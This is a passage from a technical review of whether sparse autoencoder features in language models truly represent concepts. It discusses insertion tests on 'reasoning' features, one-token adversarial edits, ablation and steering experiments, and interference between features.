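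Other examples are less clear. One supposed non-reasoning text begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and the writer then works out where to find the right pressure and which tire looks low. Many people would call that simple reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they are supposed to keep. In one trace, the writer considers the state of AI research and recalls which areas have attracted attention lately, but the paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A feature for deliberation should fire on the trace but not the paraphrase, yet the procedure counts this as a failure. Gemini wrote and classified the texts, and the paper reports no independent check of whether they contained reasoning.

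### Would any feature have passed?

A search for counterexamples shows that exceptions exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Suppose a good feature fires on 90% of faithful paraphrases and 5% of texts without reasoning. If Gemini could write 50 texts of each kind over ten rounds, it would have an 89% chance of finding at least three paraphrases that don't activate the feature, and a 46% chance of finding at least three texts without reasoning that do. About four in ten such features would fail on both counts, even if Gemini didn't use earlier results to choose new texts. Because it does, the true figure would probably be higher.

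The obvious control is to run the same procedure on a feature whose meaning we already know. Neither the paper nor its appendices report one. The feature for transit infrastructure would be a reasonable choice because many wordings can express its concept. If Gemini quickly found three false positives and three false negatives for that feature too, its verdict on the "reasoning" features would be weak evidence.

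The speed of the search gives some indirect evidence of how often the features fail. Ma and colleagues report that 75% of features reached a result within two rounds, when Gemini had written at most ten texts of each kind. A feature that misses 10% of paraphrases would miss at least three of ten only about 7% of the time. Most of the candidates therefore probably miss far more than 10%, unless the texts themselves are at fault. These figures cover 153 features, and they don't explain why the other 95 are missing. Three of the 153 ran to the limit of ten rounds, so the search may not have found the required examples for them.

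Another study suggests that SAEs can pass at least part of such a test. Wang and colleagues contrast "Please wait by the entrance", which has the cue word but no backtracking, with a sentence that describes turning back from a blocked route without using "wait". After they removed the cue words from passages with backtracking, two SAEs that encode single tokens detected less than 5% of the passages, while the SAE that encodes the average over a stretch of text detected 66%. This shows that some SAEs capture more of this behaviour than its usual vocabulary, though they may still give false alarms on other passages. Nobody seems to have run Gemini's search on these features.

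Ma and colleagues say their tests don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features, so their conclusion is narrower than "SAEs have no reasoning features". The evidence is strongest against the common practice of comparing two sets of texts and labeling the features that differ most "reasoning".

### Fooled or mislabelled

Suppose a feature fires on "wait" in "Please wait by the entrance". To find out whether this is a false trigger, we could insert "wait" into 100 ordinary passages and count how often the feature fires on it. If it fires in 95 of them, it is a word-form feature, and its label should be "wait". If it fires in 5, and otherwise fires mainly on passages where someone changes a plan, it has a few false triggers. If it fires in 40, the word matters but so does something else in the passage, and we would need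 to find out what.

Ma and colleagues report average effects instead of these rates, so we can't sort their candidates this way. A candidate with a d of 0.3 might respond reliably to one of its three inserted tokens and not to the other two, or it might respond to all three only occasionally. We'd have to insert each token separately to find out. The features for "First, I need to" look mislabelled.

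The unexpected token may also be a cue that changes what the model does next, which neither description covers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that certain words can make a language model start to reason. Inserting such a cue early in the response of Olmo-3-7B, a model with public training data, led to more reasoning and higher accuracy on mathematics problems. The cue can be arbitrary. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data and retrained the model, "chicken" became a cue for reasoning.

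A feature that fires on "okay" could therefore indicate that the model is about to reason, even though the passage so far contains no reasoning. Ma and colleagues inserted cues into fixed passages and did not let the model continue the text, so their test can't detect this. To check, we could let the model continue after the inserted word and compare what it writes when the feature fired and when it didn't. If the model starts to reason mainly when the feature has fired, "about to reason" would be a better label than either "reasoning" or "okay".

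### Steering with the same features

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three candidate features from layer 22. They added each feature's decoder direction, scaled to twice the feature's highest activation on the reasoning traces. They tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

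| Steering | Accuracy on AIME | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe these changes as minimal in the abstract, and in a plain-language summary they say that changing such features has little effect on performance. That doesn't fit the GPQA results, where two of the features cut accuracy by about half. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Adding enough of almost any direction could cause that. The experiment used only one steering strength and included no unrelated features for comparison, so it gives little evidence about what these three features represent.

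Other researchers report improvements from steering features. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, report that amplifying their reasoning features raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made traces 20.5% longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a gain of 7 percentage points from redirecting a model's reasoning strategy. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), treats results like these as compatible with the insertion tests. Features can change how a model reasons even if "abstract reasoning" is the wrong label for them. The method with the 7-point gain begins by choosing features that make certain keywords more likely, so its success doesn't show that the features represent more than those words.

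### Changing a single token

Ma and colleagues inserted words that already tend to activate a feature. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) allowed any token, but changed or added only one per sentence. They took pairs of unrelated sentences, such as a business headline and a sports headline, and chose features that were strongly active for one and inactive for the other. They then tried to activate each feature by editing the sentence where it was inactive.

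Li and colleagues report that they could manipulate over 60% of the features they selected. They tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and found similar trends across four sets of sentences. They consistently failed to manipulate features chosen only because they had the lowest activation on a sentence. They think many of these features were dead, meaning no input fires them.

After each sentence, they added the prompt "The previous sentence is about" and recorded the features' activations at the end of the prompt, not on the changed token. As in Karne's experiments, the results therefore describe the whole sentence and don't directly show why a feature would fire on "bank" itself. The experiment also doesn't test interference, which is one suspected mechanism.

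Li and colleagues also measured the overall overlap between two inputs, which is the share of their most active features that they have in common. Changing one token could roughly double a sentence's overlap with an unrelated sentence, from 27% to 61% in one example.

In a control test, GPT-4.1-mini replaced single words with synonyms. This never changed whether a selected feature was on or off. But about three in ten of the most active features changed, leaving an overlap of 66% to 73% with the original sentence, depending on the model and SAE.

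For switching features on, the 0% for synonyms can't be fairly compared with the 60% for crafted tokens. The synonym test used the features with the lowest activation on each sentence, and crafted tokens could not fire those either. The comparison therefore doesn't show that false triggers require deliberate effort. The 0% for switching features off is more informative, because it shows that a sentence's strongest features stay active when one word changes.

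The 30% loss of overlap matters more for an unexpected firing. Many features start or stop firing when a word changes, so if the "rivers" feature fires weakly on a loan sentence and stops when we replace "approved" with "granted", that is only weak evidence of interference. We would need to reword the sentence several times and compare how often the feature keeps firing with how often it does so after similar changes to sentences about rivers.

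### Does the new token carry the concept?

A firing triggered on purpose is false only if the changed sentence doesn't contain the concept that the feature detects. Li and colleagues assume that changing one token changes the meaning only a little. Specifically, the difference in meaning between two texts is at least L₁ and at most L₂ times the number of changed tokens, where L₁ and L₂ are constants. The lower limit is less plausible for synonyms, because swapping one for another hardly changes the meaning. Short headlines make the upper limit less plausible, since some have only five tokens and one token is a fifth of the text.

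In the published example where overlap rose from 27% to 61%, the original headline was "Federated sales decline in August", the changed headline was "Federated defenses decline in August", and the unrelated headline was about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj. "Defenses" is a common word in sports reports, so it is reasonable for the changed headline to share more features with another sports headline.

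The examples for individual features raise the same question:

| New token | Sentence it went into | Sentence that normally fires the feature | Possible link |
|---|---|---|---|
| "estate" | Google's shares on their first day of trading | Owners looking for a ballpark deal | Property |
| "/>" | Archives and recipes | Software that compares documents | Markup and documents |
| "computer" | An actor's performance | A poor attempt at directing a film | None obvious |

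In the first example, replacing "bounce" with "estate" raised the feature's rank for that sentence from 9,715th to 9th among all features. If the feature represents property, it fires correctly, even though the headline no longer makes sense. "Computer" looks more like a false trigger, unless the feature responds to awkward writing, in which case it fires correctly on the ungrammatical sentence. These are a few chosen examples, and people can find a link between almost any two words if they look for one. Without knowing what the features reliably respond to, we can't say how many of the successes are false triggers.

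Li and colleagues checked whether the language model still recognised the original subject of the changed sentences. They trained linear probes to detect broad properties of a sentence, such as whether a headline concerns business or a review is positive. All the probes were at least 90% accurate on the original sentences. On 600 changed sentences per probe, the share missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. They conclude that the changes hardly affected the model's representation and that the weakness lies in the SAE.

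The probes show that the model's activations still contained the original concept, but they can't rule out a new one alongside it. "Google shares estate up 18 in trading debut" is still about business, so a probe for business should still detect that. The activations could also contain property, in which case a property feature would be firing correctly. We'd need a second probe, trained to detect the concept of the unrelated sentence. If it stayed negative while the feature fired, the case for a false trigger would be much stronger.

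Li and colleagues offer some evidence closer to this. They read the model's continuations of "The previous sentence is about" and found that the new token rarely affected them. If the model had understood the headline as partly about property, we might expect some continuations to mention property. But they checked the continuations by hand and published only examples, and a model can represent a concept without mentioning it in a short summary.

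Finding a token that falsely triggers a feature is weak evidence of how often the feature fires falsely on ordinary text, because a search can often succeed even when false triggers are very rare. If one in 1,000 possible replacement tokens would fire the feature falsely, someone who tries 1,000 of them at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

Near-neighbour tests can show whether a crafted input is a false trigger. If "estate" fires the feature only in the Google headline, and other words for property don't fire it, the headline is a false trigger.

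## Whether the model uses the unexpected activation

The tests so far show which inputs make a feature fire, but not whether the firing affects the model's output. The SAE only describes the language model's activations, and the model never uses the SAE's output. To find out whether the "rivers" feature matters on "bank", we have to change the model's activations and see which predictions change, as Bricken and colleagues did with their DNA feature.

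Removing the feature's activation on "bank" in a loan sentence should hurt predictions that depend on lending if lending is the feature's second meaning. If the activation is a false trigger, removing it should change little, or mainly disturb predictions about rivers.

### Removing the feature from "bank"

1. Write unfinished sentences in which the feature fires on "bank" and the next word depends on lending, e.g. "The loan came from the bank, which charged a high rate of".
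2. Choose the words to measure before running anything: lending words such as "interest", river words such as "flood", forms of the word itself such as "banking", and some unrelated words.
3. Replace the activation on "bank" with the SAE's reconstruction, and record the logits of these words.
4. Set the feature to zero on "bank", leave everything else alone, and record the logits again.
5. Do the same with other features that fire about as strongly on "bank", as a control.

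The effect of removing feature i is then

Δ = L(ĥ − zᵢdᵢ) − L(ĥ)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, zᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and L is the rest of the model, up to the logits. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline because comparing with the original activation would mix the effect of removing the feature with the SAE's reconstruction error. Cho and colleagues avoided the problem by editing the original activation directly.

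Of the two features from the theory section, one points midway between rivers and lending. The other points at rivers but fires on the loan sentence because its direction overlaps by 0.2 with lending and with each of two other concepts. Suppose lending has strength 2 in that sentence and each feature's decoder direction matches its encoder direction.

| Removed feature | Activation on "bank" | Taken from lending | Taken from rivers |
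|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers and lending | 0.91 | 0.65, or 32% | 0.65 |
| Rivers only, fired by interference | 0.70 | 0.14, or 7% | 0.70 |

Both removals push the model away from rivers by about the same amount, so a fall in the river words is weak evidence for either explanation. So is a small fall in the lending words, because the false trigger causes one too. The evidence for a second meaning is a fall in the lending words that is large compared with both the fall in the river words and the effect of the control features. However, a broad concept such as "stores and flows" would produce the same result.

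Removing a word-form feature could also lower the probability of lending words, especially in an early layer. If later layers need the information that the word is "bank" to represent the sentence as being about a lender, removing it will make the model worse at predicting "interest". We can tell the two kinds of feature apart with sentences about blood banks, where removing a word-form feature should hurt predictions such as "donor" but removing a lending feature should not.

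*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the input tokens that switch a feature on from the output tokens that it makes more likely. The two lists can differ. For example, a feature that fires on "bank" might mainly make "account" more likely. It is therefore worth also measuring the tokens whose logits the decoder direction raises most, although that list leaves out the effects of later layers.

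Testing a feature in one sentence is not enough, because a feature can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed features from many contexts in Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often changed them within a few directions. Features tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had diffuse effects, which makes sense because the affected word depends on what the model is copying. So a feature may have a single function even if removing it lowers the logit for "interest" in one sentence and for "Tuesday" in another.

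### Amplifying a feature with an unrelated label

Gong, Lai and colleagues (*Signal in the Noise*, 2025, for ICLR 2026) mostly amplified features instead of removing them, to test whether strengthening one feature makes the model more likely to write words associated with another, seemingly unrelated one.

They used existing SAEs for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature, and an embedding model turned the labels into vectors. Gong and colleagues then grouped the labels by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every label in its own cluster and keeps merging the most similar clusters until none are similar enough. They repeated this with cut-offs of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 for the cosine similarity. For each target feature, they picked partners from other clusters and sorted them by interference, by which they mean the cosine between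 the two features' directions. (Unlike Costa and Tolooshams' measure, this ignores how often the features fire together.)

The loosest cut-off, a similarity below 0.40, still keeps 89.6% of all pairs of labels in one layer of Pythia-70M. The strictest keeps 14%. The main pattern appeared at all four cut-offs.

They intervened in four places: on feature directions, on directions calculated from the tokens that fire a feature, on the prompt, and on single neurons. To measure the result, they took the tokens that fire the target feature at 80% or more of its maximum and calculated

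c = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Here pₜ is the probability that token t comes next, and sₜ is its highest cosine similarity to any of the target's tokens. They report the relative change in c. Because c includes tokens that are only similar to the target's, it can rise even if none of the target's own tokens becomes more likely, so they also report the total probability of those tokens alone.

Amplifying a feature with an unrelated label shifted predictions towards the target, and more so when the two directions overlapped more. This held after controlling for label similarity. Part of the result follows from geometry. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also adds 4 units along the other. The experiment shows that later layers respond to that overlap, but we would expect them to respond whether the overlap is accidental or reflects a real relation between the concepts.

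The directions calculated from tokens had effects about ten times as large, but the size of these effects hardly depended on the overlap, and directions from the target's own tokens worked less well than those from the tokens of unrelated features. Overlap between SAE features therefore can't be the main explanation for these effects. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues kept the strength that worked best, which inflates the results, so comparisons with random features are more informative than the size of the shift.

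### What carried over to larger models

Gong and colleagues then tested three larger models without using SAEs for them. They added text associated with interfering features to prompts, and counted how often words of a target type rose into the 30 most likely predictions. The table shows the gain over text made from random tokens, in percentage points:

| Target type | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
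|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Numbers | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| People | +2.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Animals | +1.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Emotions | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Colours | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Time | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

In 15 of the 24 comparisons, the gain was statistically significant, meaning 1.3 points or more. The median gain is only about 1.6 points, although the abstract describes the transfer as reliable. The results in the two small models make the explanation less certain. The effect should be clearest there, because Gong and colleagues had measured the interference in those models, but the text beat random tokens for only three of the eight types in Pythia-70M and five in GPT-2 Small.

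Changing the activations of the larger models directly worked much better. For some target types, over 95% of attempts brought more of the relevant words into the top ten predictions. But this required tuning the strength of the change, and strong interventions can disrupt a model's behavior more broadly. Even at a quarter of the original strength, 149 of 174 interventions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

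### Errors, or structure that the labels miss

Gong and colleagues also found 459,229 pairs of features that interfere in both small models despite having unrelated labels. They used two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, to check whether the features in each pair were related after all. DeepSeek-V3 classified 9.5% of the pairs as related and GPT-5-mini 26.8%, and at least one of the two did so for 27.7%.

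Some of the accepted pairs share a word form. For example, one feature concerns playing cards, and the other concerns studies in economics, including work by an author named Card. Their labels look unrelated because they describe meanings rather than spelling. If the playing-card feature fired on the economist's name, a response to the word form would be a better explanation than a second meaning. Both judges answered no for another pair, "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration. Gong and colleagues hypothesize that the link might be his deafness.

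A second, better-controlled test compared 3,800 interfering pairs with pairs whose labels were about equally dissimilar but whose directions hardly overlapped. GPT-5-mini chose the interfering pair as the more related one 64.3% of the time, where chance would be 50%. So the overlap provides some information about relatedness beyond label similarity, though not much.

On a conference slide, Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give some reason to take sharing between models seriously in an informal Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They study the connections between features in small artificial models. Some of these connections are useful, and others exist only because the features share too few dimensions. When they trained two models from different random starting points, only the useful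 connections matched. They call interference "essentially noise" because it doesn't help the model, but they stress that their results are preliminary.

By this standard, a pair that interferes in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small is less likely to be an accident. But even one SAE with 32,768 features has over 500 million pairs, and Gong and colleagues matched pairs across models by the similarity of their labels, so many could match by chance. Counting the matches that remain after shuffling the pairs would help estimate how many do. Pairs could also overlap in both models because their concepts often occur together in text, like "December" and "Christmas", whose overlap Prieto and colleagues found to be helpful. That overlap would be real structure but not a second meaning. The evidence so far suggests that some of the shared pairs are related in ways the labels miss, but most remain unexplained.

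### A toy model in which the concepts are known

Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts to check a feature against. An unreviewed test posted online in 2026 avoided this problem by using a toy model that stores artificial concepts in superposition. The researcher trained SAEs on the toy model's activations and matched each of 22 well-represented concepts to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction. The researcher then removed each matched feature from inputs containing only its concept, and calculated specificity as the drop in that concept's output divided by the average change in the other outputs.

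Across a good SAE and a deliberately poor one, the cosine of the match had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of the specificity. Closer matches usually had more specific effects, but there were many exceptions. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired when their concept was present, so removing them did nothing. One of these had a cosine of 0.92, above the test's threshold of 0.90 for a successful match. The 17 are 77% of all 22 matches, although a longer write-up presents them as 77% of the features that passed the threshold. In a rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed never fired when their concept was present.

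In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features never fired for their matched concepts, although their cosines were almost exactly 1 in absolute value. The rerun suggests that this happened because the toy model had stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the SAE used one feature for each pair. That feature fires for one concept but not the other. Removing it has no effect on the second concept, but pushing the activations in the opposite direction produces that concept. A feature can therefore be useless for detecting a concept and still work for steering.

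These rates may not carry over to SAEs on real models. The author tried the same procedure on GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts, but only 7 had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those never fired. The toy test also starts from a known concept and looks for its feature, whereas on "bank" we already know that the feature fires. The toy test is mainly relevant to the direction check, because even a nearly perfect cosine doesn't show that removing the feature will matter.

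### When removal changes nothing

If removing the feature from "bank" doesn't change the prediction of "interest", the firing may be stray, but the model may also have the same information elsewhere. In "The loan came from the bank", the word "loan" already points to lending. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example of such redundancy in GPT-2, on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". When a name was the answer, removing a feature for that name lowered its logit relative to the other name's by 0.67 on average, which roughly halves the odds. Prompts with other answers hardly changed. The model still got 98% of the prompts right after fifteen such features were removed at once, so a test that counted only correct answers would have missed the effect.

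Later parts of the model can also compensate for a removal. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads, the separate units within a layer, and describes the repair as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. In four models that judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Even in the unchanged model, 52 of the 81 later neurons and directions that these could reach pushed against their signal, roughly in proportion to its strength. If a feature adds 1.0 to the logit of "interest" and a later component subtracts 0.3 in response, removing the feature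 also removes the opposition, so the logit falls by only 0.7. Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because they affect words about truth and falsity, so the proportion could be different elsewhere.

They also point out that setting a unit to zero doesn't always remove its signal. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, the neutral value is 2, and zero is well below the value for false statements. This is less of a problem for an SAE feature, which has an activation of zero on most text. But if the "rivers" feature fires at 2 on "bank" in loan sentences and at 1.5 on "bank" elsewhere, a fairer test would try lowering it to 1.5 as well as to zero.

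The intervention may be too weak to produce a detectable effect. Suppose the feature fires at 8 in sentences about rivers, and removing it there lowers the river words by 0.5. If it fires at 2 on "bank", we'd expect removing it to lower the lending words by only about 0.12, even if each unit of activation has the same effect in both cases. If the effect varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.5, 20 sentences give a standard error of 0.11, which is too large to detect an effect that small. With 150 sentences the standard error is 0.04. The river sentences also serve as a check, because if removing the feature has no effect even on them, finding no effect on "bank" isn't evidence that the model doesn't use the activation there.

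Amplifying the feature is a stronger intervention, but it shows what the model would do with more of a direction than it normally has, not whether the model uses the unexpected activation. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, amplifying neurons connected to more than 500 features had very large effects, but switching them off had less effect than switching off neurons that were less polysemantic.

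### Why an effect does not reveal a meaning

Removing a feature can have a large effect that has little to do with any concept. In some models, a few extremely large values dominate the activations, and up to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that each newly trained SAE rebuilds this direction from a different set of features, and that removing those features does the most damage. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE trained in the same way, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. If the "rivers" feature carries part of this direction, removing it from "bank" could lower "interest" along with many unrelated words. Measuring the unrelated words in step 2 would reveal this.

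Even an effect on particular words doesn't prove that a feature has a second meaning. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that current methods can find features that look separate but still affect several unrelated concepts later in the model. Similarly, steering the "reasoning" features that Ma and colleagues tested caused large drops in accuracy, but those drops were weak evidence of what the features represent. Sense-selective neurons had clearer effects on one sense of a word than on the other, so the result can depend on which meaning we test.

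A false trigger can also have a large effect. In Wilkinson and Anley's digit classifier, interference caused wrong activations that were enough to change the network's answer. If the "rivers" feature fires falsely on "bank" and makes the model write about flooding, removing the feature would stop the model from doing so. This would show that the false trigger affects the output, but not that the feature stands for lending.
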